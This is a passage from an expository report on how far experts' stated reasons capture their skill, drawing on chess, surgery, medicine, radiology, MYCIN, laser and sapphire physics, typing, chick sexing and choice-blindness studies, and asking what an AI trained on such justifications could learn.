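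The second gap is harder to close, but questions may still help. The Dutch master Lodewijk Prins chose the same move, and de Groot let him add to his report straight afterwards. His original report didn't explain how he found the capture. Afterwards he said that he had first thought of taking on d5 with a knight, found that it failed, and then got the idea of taking with the bishop first and postponing the knight capture by a move. He had originally said that he looked at a bishop move to h6 because it would weaken f7. Now he added that if it proved even stronger than the capture, he would not have to work out all the capture's variations. He could explain his interest in a knight move to e4 less well, attributing it to "feeling" and personal preference, though he then named two weaknesses that the move might exploit. These additions may be partly reconstruction, but they include information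 about how he found his candidate moves that his first report lacked.

Questioning players is least likely to explain why they never considered a move. Another Dutch master, Nico Cortlever, talked for 18 minutes, considered many first moves and chose a quiet rook move. He never mentioned the winning capture as a first move, and neither did many of the weaker players. De Groot's explanation is that they were reluctant to consider giving up a strong attacking bishop for a knight. This is plausible, but it is an analyst's explanation, and Cortlever himself could only have guessed why the move didn't occur to him. The same problem applies to moves that good players rightly ignore. If asked why he didn't move a rook, Keres could no doubt have found something wrong with the move, but he would have been judging it for the first time.

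Euwe, who also chose the capture, named some of the features behind his verdict: Black's knight on f6 was weak, his bishop on e7 lacked protection, and his bishop on c6 stood badly. Keres might have said the same if asked. But a list of features does not show how much they are worth together. The Czech grandmaster Salo Flohr chose to take the bishop on c6 with a knight, the move that scored only 7, partly because of two real advantages, a pair of bishops for White and weak pawns for Black. Alekhine considered the same move and called its advantages very agreeable, "but the position promises more", and chose the winning capture. He was right, but his report would not teach a learner how to tell when a position promises more.

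De Groot's analysis can supply the missing proof that White wins. An AI trained on that proof would learn something true about the position. But the proof does not describe how Keres made his judgement, because he did not calculate nine moves ahead.

### What players can and cannot say

Players in these sessions could nearly always report the lines they calculated. Each step is a move with a standard name, and a listener can check it on the board. They could also use shared chess concepts, such as a weak pawn, a pin or an undefended piece. They said much less about why they considered some moves and not others, or how they combined the features of a position into an overall judgment. The same is probably true in Go, where a player can describe a ladder move by move but may be unable to explain why a move is "good shape".

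No study has tested this division directly, by giving players' words to learners and measuring which parts of the skill the learners pick up. The evidence for it comes from a few dozen think-aloud reports, read closely by one researcher, and from experiments on memory and speed that had other aims. The evidence is strongest for the selection of candidate moves. De Groot's grandmasters and experts calculated about the same amount but found very different moves, and hardly anything they said explained the difference. For overall evaluation, the evidence is mostly examples like Alekhine's.

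Players also differ in how much they can say. Keres mentioned 22 moves and Euwe 76 before they reached the same winning capture. Euwe said that thinking aloud hardly disturbed him, and he organised his thoughts into explicit plans. Flohr found it very difficult and kept falling silent. De Groot considered chess thinking "typically non-verbal", but noticed that players tend to turn experience into explicit knowledge when they write a chess column or give lessons. If so, a developer might get fuller justifications from a grandmaster who teaches than from an equally strong one who only plays.

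De Groot also believed that three or four think-aloud reports from one player were probably worth twenty of his games to someone studying his methods and style, but he did not measure this. His estimate doesn't establish whether a program trained on commentary would gain anything similar, since the program has to learn to choose good moves, not just recognise who played them.

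## What do doctors and surgeons leave out when they explain their decisions?

The chess studies showed that players' reports were incomplete, but not by how much, because nobody had a full list of what a player should have mentioned. For some surgical procedures, researchers have compiled such a list and counted how much of it surgeons mention when they teach. Besides leaving things out, doctors can misstate their reasons by naming factors that don't predict their decisions. If an expert leaves something out, an AI trained on justifications may still learn it from the recorded actions, but a misstatement gives the AI a false account of how the expert decides.

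### Lessons with half the steps missing

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. In 2010, researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching it and compared their words with a reference list of 46 items. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) gives the average omissions:

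| Kind of item | Number on the list | Number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |

Altogether the experts left out about 28 of the 46 items, or 60%. Even when they mentioned an action, they seldom explained how to perform it, doing so for only 13% of the actions on the list.

*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) had found much the same with colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible scope. The three surgeons in the study were all known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, so they were probably not holding back to spare the trainees. The surgeons mentioned between 46% and 61% of the 26 steps, but explained how to perform only 26% to 50% of them.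 One step was to get rid of loops in the sigmoid colon, an instruction that is of little use to a trainee who doesn't know how to do it.

The surgeons mentioned only 25% to 43% of the decision points. Even mentioning all of them would not have conveyed the whole skill. For example, one decision point was judging how hard one can push without causing harm, and a surgeon could get credit for mentioning that judgement without being able to say how hard is too hard.

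Surgeons may leave out even more when they describe a procedure from memory. *Identifying the cognitive demands on experts' decision making in liver transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) cites a 2012 study by Clark and colleagues in which surgeons who recalled a procedure unaided omitted almost 70% of what novices need to know. Clark and Sullivan were authors of both the 2012 study and the colonoscopy study, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

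### How researchers decide what is missing

The reference lists come from cognitive task analysis, a set of structured interview and observation methods used to identify the steps and decisions that experts omit. In the colonoscopy study, each surgeon first described the procedure freely and tried to add anything missing from the filmed lesson. An investigator then went through the film with the surgeon and asked about the thinking behind each stage. She turned the answers into a list of steps and decisions, kept the essential ones, and checked which the surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

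Morozova and colleagues interviewed four liver transplant surgeons in Edinburgh using standard questions. They asked each surgeon to break the operation into three to six steps and say which ones took the most thought. They used eight further prompts to elicit examples, the cues the surgeon relied on, and the reasons a novice would find the task difficult. The surgeons sometimes struggled to recall a specific case, because operations in which their expertise had prevented a complication were not memorable. Interviews that rely on memorable cases may therefore miss the skill that prevents complications.

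A list made this way contains only what some expert eventually said. If no surgeon can describe how safe tissue feels, the feeling never gets onto the list, and its omission isn't counted. The omission rates therefore mostly measure what surgeons could say but don't, which Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and reveal little about what they couldn't describe however they were questioned.

The lists can also exaggerate omission. A surgeon may skip "obtain informed consent" because the trainee already knows to do it. When researchers merge several surgeons' accounts, each surgeon may appear to omit steps that only the others perform. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017) interviewed three surgeons about each of several basic skills. Only 30% to 48% of the steps for a given skill appeared in all three accounts, and each surgeon left out 27% to 40% on average. Some of those gaps may be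 differences in technique. In a preliminary analysis of 64 interviews, *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* found that anaesthesiologists interpreted and managed the same simulated case differently.

The samples are also very small. With three experts and five decisions, the 73% figure comes from about 11 omissions out of 15 opportunities. If each expert had mentioned one more decision, it would have been 53%. A single analyst made and applied the colonoscopy list, so nobody knows whether a second analyst would have scored the lessons the same way. The finding that good teachers leave out a large part of a procedure has recurred often enough to be credible, but the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to other procedures, let alone other fields.

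Structured interviewing recovers some of what experts leave out. In the cricothyrotomy study, experts described 20 of the 46 items (44%) without prompting and 31 (66%) with it. The other 15 were on the list because someone else had mentioned them, so a developer would learn more by interviewing several experts than by relying on one.

Some evidence suggests that learners benefit from cognitive task analysis. OrthoEvidence's *Cognitive Task Analysis improves understanding of femoral IM nailing* summarises a 2018 trial in which 22 medical students learned how surgeons repair a broken thigh bone with a metal rod. Students who used a tool based on cognitive task analysis understood the procedure better than those who used a standard manual, though this does not necessarily mean they could perform it better.

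Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that the method takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured. A developer might spend that time once per procedure, but could hardly do so for each of thousands of recorded actions.

### Factors that doctors name but do not use

Researchers can detect a misstatement only by comparing what an expert says with what the same expert decides, over many decisions. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) made this comparison in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, with 35 general practitioners around Plymouth, England. They studied when the doctors would prescribe lipid-lowering drugs, which reduce blood cholesterol and the risk of heart disease.

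Each doctor judged the same 130 imaginary patients on a computer. The screen gave 13 facts about each patient, such as cholesterol level, age, diabetes and smoking, and the doctor clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely he or she was to prescribe. The researchers then used multiple linear regression to find the weights that best predicted each doctor's ratings from the facts:

rating ≈ w₁ × cholesterol + w₂ × hypertension + … + w₁₃ × personality

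The rating and the facts are in standardised units, so a weight of 0.4 on a fact means the predicted rating rises by 0.4 standard deviations when that fact rises by one and the others stay the same. A weight near zero means the doctor's ratings hardly changed with that fact.

In real patients, many of these facts go together. Older people more often have high blood pressure, for example, so it would be hard to tell whether a doctor was responding to age or blood pressure. The researchers avoided this problem by generating the patients at random, with a correlation of less than 0.2 between any two facts. Smokers and non-smokers were therefore largely similar in other respects, and a consistent difference in their ratings was probably due to smoking.

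Afterwards, an interviewer asked each doctor how each fact had affected the decisions and how much it had mattered, from 0 to 10. The answers made up the doctor's stated policy, meaning the factors and weights an expert claims to use, as opposed to those that predict the expert's actual decisions. For six of the facts, the results were:

| Fact about the patient | Average weight in the ratings | Doctors significantly more likely to prescribe (of 33) | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Median stated weight |
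|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 0.38 | 31 | 34 | 9 |
| Keener on treatment | 0.17 | 16 | 27 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 0.15 | 20 | 28 | 7 |
| Signs of arteriosclerosis | 0.09 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Hypertension | 0.06 | 7 | 27 | 6 |
| Family history of heart disease | 0.06 | 7 | 31 | 7 |

The doctors gave family history the same median weight as diabetes, but diabetes had a much larger effect on their ratings. They erred mostly by claiming to use facts that had little effect on the ratings. When they claimed to ignore a fact, it usually did have little effect.

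The counts probably exaggerate how many doctors were wrong about whether they used a factor, because a small weight can be real without being statistically significant. If the 13 facts explained between 30% and 50% of the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight estimated from 130 patients would have to reach roughly 0.13 to 0.15 to count as significant. A doctor who gave family history a true weight of 0.1 would then usually seem to have ignored it. But the doctors were wrong about how much family history mattered. They gave it an importance of 7, against 9 for cholesterol, while its average effect on their ratings was less than a sixth as large as cholesterol's.

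Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors knew these risk factors were medically relevant but found it too complicated to weigh them all intuitively. Doctors clicking through 130 imaginary patients may also use fewer facts than they would with a real one. The interviewer asked about the decisions as a whole, whereas a justification in training data concerns a single action. A doctor explaining a single prescription might be more accurate, or might just list every risk factor the patient had. An AI trained on such lists could learn to mention family history whenever a patient had one, and so match the doctor's words closely, without learning anything about which patients get the drug.

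Some of the doctors' stated reasons contained information that the weights did not. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 11 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, and only three were more likely. Some said treating cholesterol was a waste when smoking was the greater danger. Others withheld the drug to pressure patients to quit, and others asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. These reasons could lead to different decisions about a smoker who was seriously trying to quit, but an AI that had learned only a negative weight for smoking could not tell these doctors apart.

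### What radiologists see in half a second

The general practitioners were judging facts that had names, but a radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, has to find the relevant features in a picture. In BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe says radiologists often report "hunches" after their first glance at an image.

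Wolfe helped test these hunches in a study by Karla Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. In four experiments, 49 breast specialists viewed mammograms for half a second each and rated how abnormal each one looked. In three of the experiments, they also clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality. The researchers had chosen only subtle cancers.

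The researchers measured accuracy by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which takes account of false alarms as well as correct detections:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a radiologist calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that they call abnormal. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero, even if the guesser calls nearly everything abnormal.

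The radiologists had a d′ of about 1 on ordinary pairs of mammograms. That corresponds to judging about 69% of images correctly if misses and false alarms are equally common, compared with 50% for guessing. According to BWH Bulletin, a hospital newsletter, the radiologists identified abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time. At a d′ of 1, that hit rate would come with false alarms on about 37% of normal images, so this would not be a safe way to diagnose patients.

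The radiologists could not say where the abnormality was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks fell in the right region, compared with 18% expected by chance. But they were better than chance at telling abnormal cases from normal ones even when they saw only the patient's other breast, which had no visible cancer, or a small patch of tissue without the lesion, so the hunch doesn't depend on glimpsing the tumour.

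Researchers could not fully explain the ability either. Asymmetry does not fully explain it, because radiologists still beat chance when the two breasts came from different women, and when they saw only one breast. Density is also an unlikely explanation, because other radiologists' density ratings had almost no correlation with the ratings of abnormality. The signal was stronger in the fine detail of the image than in its coarse features. Untrained people had performed at chance in an earlier study, so radiologists seem to acquire the ability through experience. The experimenters asked the radiologists where the abnormality was but not why they thought so, so the radiologists might have been able to say a little about what looked wrong.

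Radiologists' first impressions of a mammogram are often inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions. Only 13 reached 0.6 for consistency, the minimum standard for reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect, and agreement between radiologists was only 0.31. Looking longer may not help. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) found no consistent difference in radiologists' performance between half a second and unlimited viewing.

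Radiologists can pick up a weak but useful signal of cancer that their written findings may leave out. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms from women who later developed cancer. The radiologists could detect a difference at a glance, before there was anything specific to point to. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that first impressions contain evidence of cancer that a detailed inspection misses. A justification that named only visible lesions would not convey this evidence to an AI.

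The AI might still learn from the images what radiologists leave out of their explanations. According to *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, computer measurements of an image's texture can predict radiologists' first impressions. The image already contains the cue, so the AI doesn't need a separate sensor as it did for the baker's loaves, and it can use the radiologist's rating to learn which textures matter.

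### What MYCIN's rules left out

Long before developers could train a system on a doctor's images and ratings, they tried to build one from what doctors said. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system that chose drugs for serious infections. One of its rules covered bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. If the patient was taking corticosteroids and the evidence about the cause was only circumstantial, the rule listed *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria as possible causes, with a number for the strength of the evidence.

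MYCIN's rules worked well in a blind test. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable infection in the ten cases.

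MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, but ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better. Its performance does count against Cheng's claim that the failure of expert systems shows that rules cannot capture skill, because written rules were enough in this test to match specialists at choosing drugs. But MYCIN had the great advantage of working from written case summaries. People had already examined the patients and decided what was worth recording, so it didn't need the kind of perception that radiologists struggle to explain.

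William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, found out what MYCIN's rules lacked when he tried to teach them to medical students with a tutoring program he built, GUIDON. MYCIN could answer "why?" only by giving the rule it was applying and the goal it was pursuing. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN had no record of why the rule itself was correct.

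His best-known example is the rule not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The rule leaves out the reason: the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor can follow the rule in ordinary cases without knowing this. But a doctor who does know it can see that stained teeth may be acceptable if a child has a deadly infection and no other drug will work. A program that has only the rule has no basis for making that exception.

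The rules also didn't state why MYCIN asked its questions in a certain order. A rule's author could sensibly put the patient's age before a question about alcoholism, so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child drank. In other places the order was arbitrary, because MYCIN tried competing rules in the order its builders had entered them. A student watching the program couldn't have told which sequences were worth copying.

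The doctors could not always supply the missing reasons. Clancey reports that when his team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not say why the rules were correct. When they did answer, they were so slow and tentative that he doubted they had consciously gone through the steps they described when making decisions. So a doctor may be able to state a rule that reproduces a decision but not the reason for the rule. A justification that cites the rule may be true and still give an AI no help with cases the rule doesn't fit.

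Clancey later doubted that the rules had simply come from the doctors' heads. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and writes that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The computer scientists had devised new concepts and causal models, and the team had spent years testing and revising parts of the system. MYCIN's score therefore reflects what doctors and programmers could write down together over several years, which is probably far more than a doctor would say when asked to justify a single prescription.

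## What does hands-on craft show about skills that instructions fail to pass on?

MYCIN worked from written case summaries, but people who build apparatus or sort live animals handle the material itself, so their written accounts may leave out even more. Craft instructions are also simple to test by giving them to someone who has never done the job and seeing whether the result works.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

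In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, which used gas at a much higher pressure than earlier gas lasers did. At such pressures, an electric current tends to collapse into a spark, which the laboratory prevented by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

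Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reports that nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Many failed after their first visit and had to go back or call again. Advice from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser was not enough, as two attempts showed.

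Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A developer who pays experts to be frank might avoid this secrecy.

But even frank builders could not have passed on everything, because they did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (how strongly it resists changes in current), which people then considered insignificant. A Canadian scientist spotted this only because of his previous experience. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave a simpler example. Someone working from a correct circuit diagram, which doesn't show distances, would naturally put the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the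 bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Laser builders also passed on requirements that turned out not to matter. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An AI trained on the first laboratory's reasons would have learned to require precision that wasn't needed.

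Collins admits that his case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and few scientists had learned its tricks during training. He also could not separate the effects of contact. A visit to a working laser supplies technical details, but it also convinces visitors that persistence will pay off. The articles of 1970 and 1971 could also have been more detailed. Collins mentions a later one with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university group set out to build a laser from it, and began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before he knew whether the group had succeeded.

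### Measuring the quality of sapphire

Collins came closer to listing the missing knowledge in a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). He followed physicists at Glasgow University who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A material's Q indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell with a high Q rings for a long time. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, which no Western laboratory had matched.

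To measure Q, a physicist hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it ring, and uses a laser to track how fast the vibration fades. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is, so most of the craft is in preventing these losses.

In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q measurement. The Glasgow team then tried 20 suspensions on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, until he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in June 1999, and after a further week the team measured a high Q. It got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the result did not depend on a special Russian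 crystal. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

By watching Checkhov, the team identified several differences between his practice and its own:

| | Glasgow's earlier practice | Checkhov's practice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | About as long as in a full-scale detector | As short as possible | Keeps the suspension from vibrating in step with the crystal and draining its energy |
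| Vacuum | Two and a half hours of pumping before each run | About half that, with the best vacuum saved for final runs | Leaves time for more trials |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk | Loses little energy and is easier to clamp |
| Grease | A laboratory grease | Pork fat, or grease from his own skin | Reduces friction between thread and crystal |
| Repetition | Tempted to accept a value after a morning of similar results | Kept making tiny changes for days | Finds losses that a few runs would miss |

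Checkhov could have explained most of this in a letter if he had known what the Glasgow group was doing differently. Collins calls this problem mismatched salience. A difficult experiment has countless variables, and the expert and the learner pay attention to different ones, so the expert does not know what to mention and the learner does not know what to ask.

Vladimir Braginsky, who led the Moscow physicists, had already written in a book with two colleagues that a film of grease between thread and crystal, such as pork fat, was important. But they had no words for the right amount. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. A Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease that the thread left on the crystal, and told Collins "there's a feel for what's enough". Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, meaning knowledge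 that people pass on by pointing, demonstrating or feeling. The right amount might still be put into words, since someone could weigh the thread before and after greasing it and compare the results.

Collins thinks physicists could give readers some idea of the patience required by reporting how many attempts a result took. In his invented example, the first success takes 17 months and about 165 runs, and later samples take about seven runs each. A newcomer would then know how long to persist, though not what to change between runs.

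His classification also includes abilities that people may never be able to put into words, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. He found no sign that the Moscow group had passed any of these on to the Glasgow group, because the two already shared the same broad scientific language. The study is therefore weak evidence that the missing knowledge could not be put into words. Personal contact may not have been essential either, since an Australian group briefly mentioned an independent replication in July 1999.

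### Typists who cannot place the keys

Typing is a useful contrast, because anyone can look up where the keys are. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues found in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard* (2013) that skilled typists' explicit knowledge of the layout is incomplete and inaccurate. In the main test, described in Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), a hundred people typed at an average of 72 words per minute with 94% accuracy. They then had 80 seconds to write the letters on a blank keyboard, and on average they placed only 15 of the 26 correctly.

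The typists knew somewhat more than this suggests. When asked about one key at a time, they were right 79% of the time, still well below their accuracy when typing. *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) reports that typists who had to imagine the keyboard judged the direction from one letter to another more slowly and less accurately than typists who first typed the two letters. People may therefore recover some of what they know by performing the action and noticing what they do.

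The researchers also had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak layout, which puts the keys in different places. Once they were reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters on average. The researchers concluded that typists never consciously memorise the layout, even at the start. If so, typing does not fit the account in which learners begin with stated steps that become automatic with practice. But the typists were tested after becoming proficient, so they may have relied on explicit knowledge earlier and then lost some of it.

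A picture of a keyboard would teach a typist where the keys are in seconds, but it wouldn't make anyone type at 72 words per minute, which takes practice. A typist's ignorance of the layout would also barely hinder an AI, because a log of what the typist pressed already shows where every key is.

### A one-minute lesson in chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible because they eat feed and lay no eggs. Professional sexers can sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. They open the chick's vent and look for less than a second at the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. Many say they don't know how they decide. One sexer recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that such accounts have attracted philosophers interested in knowledge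 without justification.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, showed that much of this skill is easy to describe. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 pictures. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed that the difference could be used to tell the sexes apart. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram in training.

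To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar had 36 people with no experience judge the same 18 pictures, half of which showed males. Some then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shapes to look for. All 36 judged the pictures again in a different order, and five professional sexers judged them once.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices given the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
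| Novices given no instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | |

The instructions also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. Before the novices read them, their accuracy on each picture correlated at only 0.21 with the professionals'. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the novices were now relying on much the same cue as the professionals.

Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that the instructed novices could match professionals on the job after a minute of reading. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. If each type had appeared as often as it does in ordinary flocks, the professionals would have scored an expected 84% and the instructed novices 90%. Both scores are still far below what professionals achieve with live chicks. A sexer can press on a live chick to make the bead change shape,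 but can't do this with a photograph. All five professionals misjudged one picture in which a hollow bead appeared to bulge. The novices also never had to hold a chick and expose the bead.

The design had weaknesses too. The researchers found their rule in the same 18 pictures they used for the test, so the scores don't show how well the rule works on new pictures. The instructed novices were also at a different university from the others, although the two groups began with similar scores and only the instructed group improved.

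Professionals estimated that it took them an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best. Much of the later learning was about rare types in which the usual difference isn't apparent. The simple rule can't replace that experience, but Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could shorten it.

Horsey argues that learners often fail because nothing directs their attention to the right cues. People kept poultry for thousands of years, but nobody discovered how to tell male from female day-old chicks by sight until the 1920s. This supports Christiano's idea that a short remark can save a learner a lot of inference, at least when the learner is human.

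### What could a written reason convey?

A written reason can convey knowledge that was missing from instructions only because nobody had analysed it, but someone has to analyse it first. Before his interview, Carlson might have justified a decision by writing "looks male". Afterwards he could have written "the bead is round", and a learner would have known what to look for. Interviews would not have revealed that the transformer mattered, because the people who built that laser did not know it did. To find such causes, a developer needs records of failures to compare with the successes, and expert demonstrations may contain few failures.

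When a skill needs practice even after someone has stated it, a learner can find out from a reason what to pay attention to but not how to get it right. "Not quite enough grease" is of little use by itself. If a developer stores the comment with an image of the grease and the Q measured afterwards, it becomes a labelled example. A system might learn to recognise the right amount from many such examples, though it would be learning mostly from the images and measurements. Even that may not be enough for skills of movement. A robot given the position of every key would still have to learn to control its fingers.

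Corrections are harder to supply in advance, because an expert's justification explains the expert's choice and not the learner's mistake. Trainee chick sexers sorted live birds, and experts checked the results. Even professionals asked colleagues about doubtful chicks, and settled disagreements by cutting the bird open. Checkhov could watch the Glasgow team at work and warn that a particular change would make the result worse. Christiano's procedure provides part of this kind of correction, since the human gives a move and a reason in situations that the AI has reached, but it doesn't require the human to explain what was wrong with the AI's own move. A developer could also ask for that explanation and attach it to the AI's action. Experts would have to keep commenting as the AI improved, because it would make new mistakes that their earlier comments did not cover.

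## Are the reasons experts give the ones that moved them?

When a chick sexer writes "the bead is round", anyone can check the remark by looking at the chick. It is harder to check whether the round bead made him call the chick male. He may have used some other cue and mentioned the bead because sexers are supposed to look at it. His reason would then be a rationalisation, a reason given for a decision made on other grounds. An AI trained on it would learn a true fact about chicks but would be misled about how this sexer tells them apart. The Plymouth doctors who overstated the importance of family history show that experts can be wrong about their own decisions, but most of the evidence on why this happens comes from students and shoppers.

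### Explanations that miss the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their choices mostly by working out what would plausibly have caused them. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

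In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". On average, learning a relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of these reasons may have been true, since about half of the students who answered "Tide" would presumably have done so without the word pair, but one can't tell from the reasons which students those were.

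People also cite influences that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Including it made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups were probably relying on a shared idea of what makes a story moving.

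On this account, people still tend to give correct reasons when the real influence is easy to notice and is something people expect to matter. An expert who knows his field well may therefore be right about his reasons most of the time, even if he has no more insight into his own thinking than a colleague has. He is most likely to be wrong when something outside the accepted theory influenced him, such as the texture that lets a radiologist sense a cancer before finding it. Those are also the cases in which a true justification would teach an AI something it could not get from a textbook.

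The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A factor can also change a choice without being its main cause, so people who named something else may have named a more important influence. And the researchers asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, so the results don't rule out that people report their reasons more accurately when they pay attention to their thinking as they choose.

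### Defending a choice that one did not make

In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues designed an experiment in which some of the reasons people gave for a choice could not be the real ones. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected.

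People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rose to about a quarter when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Most people explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some cited a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. They later repeated the experiment with 180 supermarket shoppers who chose between two jams or two teas, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

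Choice blindness shows that people can give fluent reasons without consulting any memory of how they chose, though it doesn't show that their reasons for genuine choices are false. But when the researchers compared people's explanations for faces they had chosen with their explanations for faces swapped in, they found few differences in how confident, detailed or emotional the explanations were. A developer therefore probably couldn't filter out rationalisations by looking for hesitant or vague explanations.

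The detection rates are weak evidence about experts, because a preference between two strangers' faces is a matter of taste and people forget it quickly. A strong Go player would very likely notice if someone swapped his move for another, because he would remember what the move was for. He might be much less likely to notice if he were annotating hundreds of his moves a week later and someone had changed a routine one.

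### What people can report

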